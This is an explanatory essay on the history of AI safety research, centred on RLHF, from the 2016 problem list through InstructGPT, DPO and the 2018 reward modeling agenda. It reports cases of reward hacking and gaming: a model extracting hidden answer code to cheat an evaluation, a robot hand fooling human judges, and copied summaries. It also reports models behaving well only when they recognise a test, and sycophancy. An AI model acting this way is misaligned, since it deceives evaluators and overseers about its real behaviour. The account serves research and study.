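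Reward hacking kept its name and became a major research area. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

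| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts 270 hours at nearly seven working weeks, so the scoring rule alone moves the estimate from a day or two of work to almost two months. The wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post, though METR reports that this didn't change its conclusions. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common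 as agents and environments grew more complex, though they thought existing systems might not show it or might be easy to correct. That forecast has held up well. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so visible, because a later model that seemed to cheat much less might only have learned to hide it.

Scalable oversight also became a field, but the term came to refer to a harder problem. The 2016 problem was mainly the cost of human judgment, which the 2017 work on learning from human preferences tried to reduce. Debate and amplification, proposed in 2018, were for questions that people can't judge unaided. By 2026 AI developers were using AI systems to supervise other AI systems, and the Singapore Consensus includes the question of how to verify the supervising systems.

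Of the five problems, safe exploration has faded most as a separate topic. It has no section in the Singapore Consensus, although it was the most studied of the five in 2016. One likely reason is that language models first learn from existing text, which involves no risky trial and error. The consensus also leaves out narrow systems such as self-driving cars, for which the problem was most obvious. Sandboxing, its main safeguard for agents, resembles the 2016 suggestion to let agents explore only within safe bounds.

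Researchers came to treat distributional shift, together with adversarial examples, as part of robustness. In 2016, the main concern was that a system wouldn't notice that its situation had changed. Researchers now also worry that a model will notice the difference between a test and real use, and will behave well only in the test. When Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model often said that it was probably being evaluated, so the testers thought their results couldn't show whether it was aligned.

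### What the list left out

Amodei and colleagues deliberately left out security, abuse, fairness, transparency and policy, which they named as urgent subjects for other work. The Singapore Consensus, by contrast, includes misuse among its main priorities, in the form of AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological weapons and sexual abuse images. Nearly all of the 2016 list would fit into the section on building trustworthy systems, one of four in the Consensus, though some of scalable oversight would fit into the section on control. The other two sections cover risk assessment and *societal resilience*, which means preparing society for the failures that prevention doesn't stop.

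Other gaps come from the cleaning robot example. A single designer builds the robot and can correct it, but anyone can download an *open-weight* model, one whose weights are public, and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Casper and Mindermann estimate that such models are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. The robot also works mostly alone. The 2016 paper discussed other agents mainly as parties that a robot might harm, whereas the consensus treats failures between AI systems as a separate problem. For example, a self-driving car that is safe among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars.

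The last of ten suggestions against reward hacking in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was to plant deliberate weaknesses as "trip wires" and watch whether an agent exploited them. The paper warned that a capable agent might see through them, but it would be too generous to credit it with predicting that models would recognise tests. The warning was a single sentence among many proposals, and hardly anyone reading it in 2016 would have had reason to notice it.

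## Learning from human preferences in 2017: the method and its first reception

The 2016 list described the problem of scalable oversight mostly as people not having time to check everything a learning system does. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people check less than 1% of their agents' behaviour and found that this was often enough. The agents learned video games and simulated robot movements without access to any score. People watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one, and the agent trained on a reward model fitted to their choices. The six researchers worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and two of them, Christiano and Amodei, had also worked on the 2016 list.

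Christiano later recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought it was impractical to train AI systems on expensive human evaluations. They therefore took little interest in the questions he cared about most, such as what to do when people can't tell whether an action is good. He hoped that a working system would remove the practical objection and get people to work on those questions.

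He wrote this more than five years later and had a stake in the story, but documents from the time are consistent with his account. In *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI*, slides from a January 2017 workshop, Krakovna (2017) listed Christiano's idea of relying less on human input by using semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. The June paper calls using human feedback directly as the reward "prohibitively expensive". So people clearly recognised the amount of human feedback needed as a problem, though these documents don't show how many thought it was fatal.

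### How the method works

The system trains its two networks, the policy and the reward model, through three processes that run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulator. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward, but the reward at each step comes from the reward model.
2. The system shows a person two clips of the agent's behaviour, each 1 to 2 seconds long. The person answers that the left one is better, that the right one is better, that they are equally good, or that it's impossible to tell.
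3. Training adjusts the reward model so that it predicts the answers collected so far. The policy then continues to learn from the updated model.

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every step, but people only say which of two clips they prefer. To connect the two, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

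R_A is the sum of the rewards the model predicts for the steps in clip A, and R_B is the same sum for clip B. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the model gives a probability of 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, that the person prefers A. Totals of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between them. The comparisons therefore can't determine the overall level of the reward, so the researchers rescaled it to a standard range.

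People sometimes make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. In the example, the probability becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.71.

The reward model learns by minimising a cross-entropy loss over all the comparisons:

loss = −Σ [ μ_A log P(A preferred to B) + μ_B log P(B preferred to A) ]

If the person chose A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0. If they called it a tie, both are ½. The system discards pairs they couldn't compare. If the predicted probability for A is 0.71, the loss is about 0.35 when the person chose A and 1.23 when they chose B. In the second case, training raises the predicted rewards for what happened in B and lowers them for what happened in A. The person doesn't mark which moments in a clip were good, but over many comparisons, whatever tends to occur in the preferred clips ends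 up with a higher reward.

The allowance for mistakes matters most when the model is very confident. Suppose A's total is 10 higher than B's and the person presses the wrong key. The loss from the slip is about 10 without the allowance and about 3 with it, so a few careless answers distort the model less.

To avoid wasting people's time, the researchers trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and mostly asked about pairs on which their predictions differed. This method was crude, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. There was better evidence for using short clips instead of single frames, which would have required many more comparisons to reach the same performance on the robot tasks. Very short clips wouldn't have saved much time per answer, because people need a moment to understand what they are looking at. Comparisons also worked much better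 than numerical scores on the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better on Atari games.

### What the agents learned

Most of the tests used tasks that already had a score, which the researchers call the true reward. They hid this score from the agent, even blacking it out on the Atari screen, and used it only to measure how well the agent did. Three other tests used behaviours that had no existing score.

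| Task | Comparisons | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Contractors for six, a researcher for two | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Contractors | Substantial learning on most, failure on Qbert |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Researchers | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A two-legged robot moving forward on one leg | 800 | Researchers | Learned with under an hour of feedback |
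| Keeping level with other cars in the racing game Enduro | About 1,300 | Researchers | Almost exactly level for much of the time |

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues also replaced the person with a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on the Ant robot, where they did clearly better. This was probably because the instructions told contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The contractors' answers therefore passed on to the agent some of the researchers' advice about how to solve the task.

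In some cases the learned reward worked better than the true one. With 1,400 synthetic answers, the robot agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward also gives credit for behaviour that usually leads to a high score, so the agent gets useful guidance earlier. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that tries actions at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns very little from the score at first. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and their agent beat one trained on the score with the same kind of algorithm, though another standard algorithm trained on the score did about as well.

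On Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level. With synthetic answers it eventually came close to ordinary training, so the problem was probably that people found such short clips of the game confusing. On Space Invaders and Breakout, the agent never matched ordinary training, even with synthetic answers. In DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) were blunter than the paper, writing that the system had failed to work at all on Qbert and Breakout.

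Each result from human feedback comes from a single training run, while the results it is compared with are averages of three or five runs, so small differences between them don't mean much. The evidence that agents can learn from human feedback is much stronger than the evidence that they learn better from it than from a score.

The backflip shows the method's purpose most directly, because people can easily recognise a backflip but find it hard to describe one in code. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that researchers spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, and that it produced a less elegant backflip than under an hour of feedback did. The paper states that the researchers themselves judged the clips for all three new behaviours, although the DeepMind announcement gave the backflip as an example of what a non-expert's feedback could teach. The evidence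 for non-expert teaching therefore comes from the standard robot tasks and games.

### When the feedback went wrong

The method was still open to reward hacking. In one test with synthetic answers, the researchers collected all the answers at the start and then trained the agent on a fixed reward model. As the agent's behaviour changed, it reached situations that the answers didn't cover, where the model's predictions were unreliable. In Pong, such an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept the ball in play endlessly. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns, to correct the model as new behaviour appears.

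OpenAI's announcement described a failure that more feedback wouldn't have fixed. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This fooled the people watching, so the reward model could predict their answers perfectly and still reward the wrong behaviour. The researchers solved this case by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth. Such a fix works only if someone notices the trick, which is much harder when the behaviour is more complicated.

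### What the result implied about cost

An Atari agent trained for 50 million steps, or about 926 hours of play at 15 steps per second. People judged 5,500 pairs of clips containing about five hours of play, a little over half a percent of the total. Each answer took them 3 to 5 seconds, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. The preprint estimates that an Atari run cost about $36 in labour, at the US minimum wage, and about $25 in computing. It argues that reducing feedback further would bring diminishing returns, because people already cost about as much as the computers.

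"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" gave strong evidence that human feedback could be practical for modern reinforcement learning. Because the method separated the reward model from the policy, a few thousand human judgments could train the reward model, which could then score millions of steps with almost no further human effort.

But the saving depends on tasks that people can judge in seconds. If each comparison took ten minutes, as it easily might for two summaries of a long report, 5,500 comparisons would take more than 900 hours. Leike, Martic and Legg wrote that the number of comparisons would have to come down for real-world problems. The Register also warned, in *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, that feedback could get expensive for tasks such as cooking a meal or sending emails. Amodei told The Register that richer feedback might help,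 such as using language or pointing at the part of the screen that showed good behaviour.

### Older methods and three reviewers

Christiano and colleagues said that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as earlier work on learning from preferences, published by Riad Akrour and colleagues in 2012 and 2014. Akrour's group had used much simpler tasks, assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-written features, and asked people to compare whole runs instead of short clips. In 2017, Christiano's group collected about a hundred times as many comparisons, using less than ten times as much human time.

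Christiano and colleagues based their way of asking for comparisons closely on a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and colleagues, who had tested their method only with simulated answers. TAMER, an earlier system by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, had also learned a reward function from real people, but it used ratings instead of comparisons, on tasks that an agent could learn far more quickly. Christiano and colleagues described their main contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, and to much more complex behaviour.

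The 2017 NIPS machine learning conference (now NeurIPS) accepted the paper and published three anonymous reviews. The reviewers disagreed about the value of its contribution. The first recommended acceptance and expected the paper to "get a lot of attention from the community", because the problem was important and the results were promising. The second called the method "a trivially extension" of earlier work and said that developing it had involved no major difficulties. The third found the paper clear and sound but "rather incremental", and was unenthusiastic if the main advance was just to use a neural network and harder test environments.

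The reviewers mostly agreed about what the researchers had done. The two critics wanted a new algorithm, and they had a good case that the paper didn't offer one. A later survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), similarly describes the paper as extending earlier preference methods to deep reinforcement learning. But researchers who doubted that human feedback was practical only needed to see an existing algorithm work with a reasonable amount of it, on tasks that the field took seriously. None of the three reviewers mentioned AI safety, and only the first praised how little human interaction the method required.

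The third reviewer also found it suspicious that synthetic answers sometimes beat the true reward. Those answers contain only part of the information in the true reward, so one would expect them to do worse. The first reviewer suggested that people might judge a clip partly by how promising the situation looks, which would give the agent extra guidance. That could explain the Enduro result but not the synthetic ones, because the program that generated the synthetic answers used only the reward inside each clip. In the conference version, Christiano and colleagues say that small changes in the scale of the rewards, or a setting that encouraged the agent to explore, could also be causes. They didn't test which explanation was right, so the third reviewer's complaint was reasonable.

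### Forum readers and the press

People who already worried about advanced AI were more enthusiastic. One commenter in an online forum thread called the paper very impressive but disliked its long list of settings that seemed to have no theoretical basis. Amodei replied that the team had taken a typical reinforcement learning system, added human feedback, and changed very little else. The commenter, who had worked on the mathematics of decision theory, then called the paper the most hopeful thing they had seen about AI progress in years.

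Amodei's reply makes the method's alleged triviality look like an advantage. A simple addition helps a great deal if the aim is to make the systems that people are already building do what people want. A donor who reviewed the year's AI safety research in December called the paper possibly their favourite of 2017, and said the method had worked significantly better than they would have expected. At the conference, the Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017) singled out how efficiently the method used limited feedback and how much better it scaled than earlier methods.

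The press mostly covered the paper as a story about keeping AI under control. Engadget (2017) compared reward hacking to pushing everything on the floor into a closet and declaring the room clean. AI Business' *OpenAI & DeepMind Team Up on AI Regulation* (2017) presented the work as a contribution to regulation, although the paper is not about law. Amodei's case for the research was calmer. Axios quoted him as saying that studying the "relatively mundane things that go wrong" in existing systems was saner than talking about a problem fifty years away.

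Markus Wulfmeier, a robotics researcher at Oxford who was not involved in the work, said in *This backflipping noodle has a lot to teach us about AI safety* that for some simple tasks a programmer could define the goal more quickly than people could teach it. He also thought it was increasingly important to make human supervision more effective, and called the paper "a small step in the right direction". In the same article, Leike suggested more varied 3D environments as the next test. Amodei told The Register that the results were limited to very simple environments, but that the method might eventually help with driving, organising events, writing or tech support. Language models, which later made the method famous, were one of several possible uses at the time.

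Some readers passed over the paper. One, who wrote a blog note also titled *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, skipped it at first because relying on human feedback seemed like a step backwards from systems that learn by themselves, and reminded them of the enormous effort people had put into labelling data by hand. They came to think of it as "a big deal" only after reading more about how hard it is to specify a goal correctly.

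## How human feedback moved to language models, and who deserves credit

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, more than five years after the 2017 experiments. In between, its researchers applied the same basic method to written text. They started from much better models, changed how they collected human judgments, and added a penalty that kept the text readable.

Christiano had wanted to use the method on language from early on. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's early work on language models, tried it with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018, but that schedule was far too optimistic. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, was even more convinced that language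 was the right place to study human feedback, and in 2018 he started a larger team to work on it. OpenAI was developing GPT-2, a transformer, at the same time. This account is Christiano's, from 2023.

### Cheerful stories and copied summaries

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights. Both the policy and the reward model began as copies of this network, so neither had to learn English from human judgments. People read an excerpt and picked the best of four continuations, which spread the effort of reading the excerpt over more options. The loss extends the 2017 formula to four options, so the predicted probability that a person picks option b is exp(r_b) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all four, where r is the reward model's score for an option.

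The main addition was a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

R(*x*, *y*) = r(*x*, *y*) − β log[π(*y*|*x*) / ρ(*y*|*x*)]

Here *x* is the excerpt, *y* the continuation, *r* the reward model's score, ρ the original model and π the policy in training. If training has made a continuation 20 times as likely and β is 0.1, the penalty subtracts about 0.3 from its reward, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Without the penalty, a model trained towards cheerful text wrote gibberish such as "easily easily easily". Ziegler and colleagues took the idea for the penalty from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and others.

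For any fixed reward, the best policy under this penalty is proportional to ρ(*y*|*x*) exp(r(*x*, *y*)/β). If β is 0.5 and one continuation scores 1 point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's becomes about 7.4 times what it was before. A small β therefore lets training change the model a lot.

The method worked well for style. With 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's happy continuations to the original model's 88% of the time, and its vivid descriptions 86% of the time. Increasing the number of comparisons to 20,000 made no clear difference.

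Summarisation was harder. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons for summarising Reddit posts and another 60,000 for summarising news articles. The table shows how often people preferred the trained model's summary to the alternative.

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The human-written summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
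| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The last row shows that the model had learned to copy. On news articles, 98% of the sentences it wrote came straight from the source. Copying made its summaries more accurate. The researchers found no unsupported claims in 29 of 30 news summaries, compared with 19 of 30 for the model trained on human-written summaries. But the labelers had probably been checking for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm accuracy, and they worked too fast for anyone to notice in time. The reward model learned the labelers' preferences, which differed from what the researchers meant by a good summary.

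Training on human feedback can push a language model towards what people dislike as effectively as towards what they like. In one accident, a bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty while the researchers were asleep. The instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote only that, in fluent English.

### Better labels and larger models

A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues went back to Reddit posts and fixed the labeling. They sent labelers large batches, which were easier to check than the earlier continuous stream of feedback. They also trained the labelers, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored their work. Labelers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

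The models were larger too, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion weights, and were first trained on human-written summaries. After training on human comparisons, the smaller one beat the original posters' own summaries 61% of the time. A model ten times its size, trained only on human-written summaries, did so 43% of the time. At 6.7 billion weights, longer summaries explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training. The models also summarised news articles well without having trained on any.

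Stiennon and colleagues tested what happens when training pushes a policy too hard toward a high score from the reward model. They trained policies with weaker and weaker penalties and asked people to judge the summaries. People liked the summaries more at first, but then their approval fell while the predicted approval kept rising. Eventually the reward model's predictions ran opposite to people's preferences. The 2017 team had seen something similar in Pong, but here the effect appeared as a smooth curve, so researchers could measure it.

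An early commenter raised two doubts about the paper. First, the people who supplied the training judgments also seemed to have done the final evaluation, so they would naturally like a model fitted to their taste. Second, the paper combined preference data with reinforcement learning without showing how much each contributed. Stiennon and colleagues had themselves noted that they lacked a comparison with a model trained on an equal amount of high-quality human-written summaries, which they couldn't afford to collect. The lack of that comparison mattered a great deal in later arguments about ChatGPT.

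### From summaries to instructions

The next step was to drop the single task. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3 on requests that customers had typed into OpenAI's interface, along with some that labelers wrote. Forty contractors provided the judgments, and training had three stages:

1. Labelers wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This is *supervised fine-tuning*.
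2. Labelers ranked several model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score from the reward model on 31,000 further prompts, with a penalty like the one from 2019.

They called the result InstructGPT. Labelers preferred the version with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At the full size, they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Labelers who had supplied no training data had similar preferences, which answers part of the 2020 commenter's first doubt. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The last training stage used less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

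InstructGPT still accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. It was no less biased than GPT-3 on the tests used, and it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be toxic, because it followed instructions better. Reinforcement learning also made it worse at some standard language tests, but Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training.

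*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) attributes the move from summaries to general question answering mostly to larger models and more human data, and places ChatGPT in the same line of work. ChatGPT applied the method to conversations and was free to use in a browser. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. OpenAI released it as a product and did not publish a test comparing it with the same model trained only to imitate good conversations.

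### Did it speed up the race?

In January 2023 Christiano defended his work on human feedback against people in AI safety who thought it had done net harm. He argued that researchers can hardly study the difficult alignment problems until someone has solved the basic ones. Warnings that human feedback will fail in some subtle way aren't persuasive if nobody has built it and seen the failure. Debate and similar proposals use the same methods for learning from expensive judgments.

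Critics of Christiano argued that RLHF made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. He replied that RLHF had mattered little to revenue so far, since imitating good examples worked nearly as well. He thought other people would have developed it anyway once it did matter commercially.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the team behind LessWrong, found this hard to believe just after ChatGPT's success. He saw RLHF as roughly the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and thought the product had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He put its effect at around $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He thought RLHF had removed a commercial bottleneck by giving developers fine control over what a chatbot said, including the kind of embarrassing remarks that had caused earlier chatbots to fail.

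Christiano pointed out that the underlying model had also improved a lot since GPT-3, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users, and that most people hadn't noticed the progress until they could easily try it. He compared two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which used supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003, which used RLHF, and judged the difference real but modest. Another participant had tried talking to text-davinci-002 and found ChatGPT clearly better, but acknowledged that their prompts might have been poor.

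The InstructGPT results somewhat support Habryka. At the largest model size, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the version trained only with supervised fine-tuning about 73% of the time, which is more than a marginal gain. But InstructGPT's training also used tens of thousands of extra human rankings. Nobody had spent the same money on more and better examples for supervised fine-tuning, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

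In February 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot for its search engine Bing, known as Sydney after its internal name, that insulted and threatened some users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka thought it showed that supervised training doesn't produce a product a company can sell. Others answered that Microsoft had probably done the supervised training badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, which text-davinci-002 didn't do. Sydney also searched the web, so users could plant pages for it to find. Gwern made a better point for Habryka's side, that average scores on tame test questions are a poor guide to how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people try to provoke it. Still, one product with an uncertain training history can't settle what supervised fine-tuning can do.

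Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they compared numbers. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion of extra investment was an increase of 2 to 5%, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed very powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed closer to 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the extra money to go more directly into general AI. Both guesses cover ChatGPT as a whole, and Habryka gave RLHF at least half the credit for its impact. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up very powerful AI by a few days.

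### Would someone else have done it?

There is decent evidence that other people would have applied human preferences to language. In 2019, at the same time as Ziegler and colleagues, a group led by Florian Böhm learned a reward from human ratings of news summaries and used it to train a model. Others had already used human feedback to train translation and dialogue systems. Ziegler and colleagues cite all of this work and describe their own contribution as trying more tasks with larger models.

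It is much less clear how soon anyone else would have built a general assistant this way. Habryka noted that the only other company he knew of that had set up its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. In 2022 DeepMind published two language models trained on human preferences, but they are weak evidence that the idea would have spread without the original team, because Irving had moved there from OpenAI and worked on both. Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose group at OpenAI built ChatGPT, would have done this or something equally good regardless. Habryka thought Schulman cared enough about safety that a forceful argument could have stopped him, though neither his claim nor Christiano's is easy to test.

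If RLHF was bound to arrive, as Christiano argues in his defence, then developing it early did less good as well as less harm. He answers that the head start was still worthwhile because it let safety researchers begin on the next problems sooner. He conceded that it helped less than he had expected, since follow-up work such as debate turned out to need much larger models.

Credit should be shared fairly widely. Christiano's group made preference learning practical in 2017, Irving extended it to language, and Jaques and colleagues supplied the KL penalty. All of this would have achieved little without the pretrained models that Radford and others built. The labelers' role is easy to overlook, but the biggest improvement between 2019 and 2020 may well have come from treating them as colleagues who needed training.

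### Is it progress on alignment?

While defending work on RLHF, Christiano warned that it could be useful, and even good for the world, without being much progress on alignment. He thought research on RLHF needed an argument that it addresses some important failure, and that improving the method isn't automatically alignment research.

If alignment means getting a system to do what its designers or users intend, InstructGPT is clearly an alignment result. A model built to continue web pages became much better at doing what people asked. Ouyang and colleagues specified that these intentions came from about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed OpenAI's instructions on prompts from OpenAI's customers. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. The case is weaker under Christiano's stricter definition, which requires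 an aligned system to be trying to do what its operator wants. RLHF rewards responses that people rate highly, and a system could produce those for other reasons.

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sort RLHF's problems by whether better RLHF could fix them. Careless or unrepresentative labelers are a *tractable* problem, since a company can hire and train people differently. *Fundamental* problems can be fully solved only by a method other than RLHF. One example is that people can't judge difficult work well. In a 2022 study that Casper and colleagues cite, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors even with unlimited time. Another is that people can be misled. The reward model learns what people approve of, so training favours whatever wins approval, including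 a confident tone when the answer is wrong.

The second fault is more worrying because a more accurate reward model doesn't fix it. The simulated hand in 2017 that only appeared to grasp an object is an example. Casper and colleagues call for adding other safeguards to RLHF rather than abandoning it, and they distinguish its use as an engineering tool from its use as a strategy for alignment. That seems right, and it's close to Christiano's position, since he had always expected the simple version of RLHF to break down.

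It's also easy to blame RLHF for too much. *Sycophancy*, telling users what they want to hear, appears in language models before any human feedback, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much RLHF adds. In the 2023 argument, one critic cited evidence that RLHF makes a model's writing less varied, but the evidence was about text-davinci-002, which had never had RLHF.

### Preference training after ChatGPT

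Much of the later work tries to keep the human preferences and simplify the rest. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists several methods that do without a separately learned reward. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023. It uses the formula for the best policy in the 2019 setup. If that policy is proportional to ρ exp(r/β), one can solve for the reward:

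r(*x*, *y*) = β log[π(*y*|*x*) / ρ(*y*|*x*)] + a term that depends only on *x*

The last term is the same for any two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula compares them. The policy's probabilities can then replace a reward model. Suppose β is 1, and training has made response A 1.5 times as likely as it was and response B half as likely. The implied probability that a person prefers A is 1.5/(1.5 + 0.5), or 75%. If the person did prefer A, training raises this probability. The procedure becomes ordinary supervised training on pairs, with no reinforcement learning.

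Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), from 2024, needs only a label for whether each response is desirable, rather than pairs of responses. These methods save a lot of engineering, but their basic versions learn from a fixed set of responses. In both the 2017 and 2019 experiments, feedback on the policy's latest behaviour gave better results in some cases.

Developers have also replaced many of the human judges with language models. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) describes a setup in which a model reads a conversation and two possible replies, then answers only "A" or "B" to show which reply better satisfies a given principle, ignoring everything else. This makes judgments cheap, but someone still has to choose the principles and check that the model applies them properly.

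By 2025, developers were supplementing preference training with training on answers that a program can check. R1, which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released in January of that year, learned to reason largely from automatic rewards, such as whether a mathematical answer was correct. For helpfulness and harmlessness, which no simple program can check, DeepSeek still used reward models based on preferences. Companies say little about how much they use each method in their newest models, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of a 2026 model's behaviour comes from human comparisons.

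The known faults persist. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that RLHF could make a model better at convincing people that its answers were right without improving the answers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users. OpenAI said this was partly because a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the reward that kept sycophancy in check. Flattery doesn't work on automatic checks such as test programs, but a model can still cheat them, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's 2026 evaluation.

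## The 2018 reward modeling agenda and what became of it

While OpenAI was starting to apply human feedback to text, Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a plan for extending the 2017 method to real work, including work too complex for people to judge unaided. The paper reported no new experiments. Its plan started with *reward modeling*, training an agent on a reward learned from people, which became a routine part of making chatbots. The plan also called for trained agents to help people judge the next agents, an approach that is still unproven.

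Leike and colleagues at DeepMind defined the *agent alignment problem* as how to create agents "that behave in accordance with the user's intentions". The user can convey these intentions in any way, such as demonstrations, scores or comparisons, and any policy that behaves as intended counts as a solution. Christiano's definition from the same year is about what a system is trying to do, so an agent that behaved well for bad reasons would meet DeepMind's definition but not his. The agenda also covers only one agent and one user, which leaves open whose preferences an agent should follow and how to weigh different people's preferences.

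The plan separates learning *what* to do, through the reward model, from learning *how* to do it, through reinforcement learning. The user only has to recognise a good outcome, and the agent has to work out which of its earlier actions led to it. When an agent misbehaves, developers can also check whether the reward model or the policy is at fault.

Leike and colleagues hoped that a correct reward would remove a class of problems at once, including harmful side effects and agents that resist being switched off. They gave a short proof that such a reward exists, by defining one that the agent receives only if its behaviour avoids all these problems. The proof is correct but doesn't help much, because nobody can list every behaviour that meets this condition. They acknowledged that a reward model might not be able to learn the reward from a realistic amount of data either.

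The agenda rests on two assumptions. One is that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. Most people learn what others want, and neural networks had already learned fuzzy concepts, such as the difference between cats and dogs, from labelled examples. The other is that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Reviewing a research paper, for example, takes much less work than writing one. Leike and colleagues gave yes-or-no questions as an exception, since checking a bare "yes" can be as hard as answering. They thought asking for an explanation would solve this, because explanations are easier to judge than to produce. But Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate, so asking for an explanation may not be enough.

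### Five expected challenges

Leike and colleagues expected five challenges and discussed ten possible remedies, most of which applied to several challenges.

| Challenge | What could go wrong | Some proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | People can't afford to give enough judgments | Learning from existing text and video; feedback in ordinary language; separate feedback on details and on the whole |
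| Feedback distribution | The reward model meets behaviour unlike its training data | Fresh feedback during training; estimates of the model's uncertainty; models built to generalise better |
| Reward hacking | The agent finds behaviour that scores well but isn't wanted | Fresh feedback; searching for the reward model's weaknesses and training on them |
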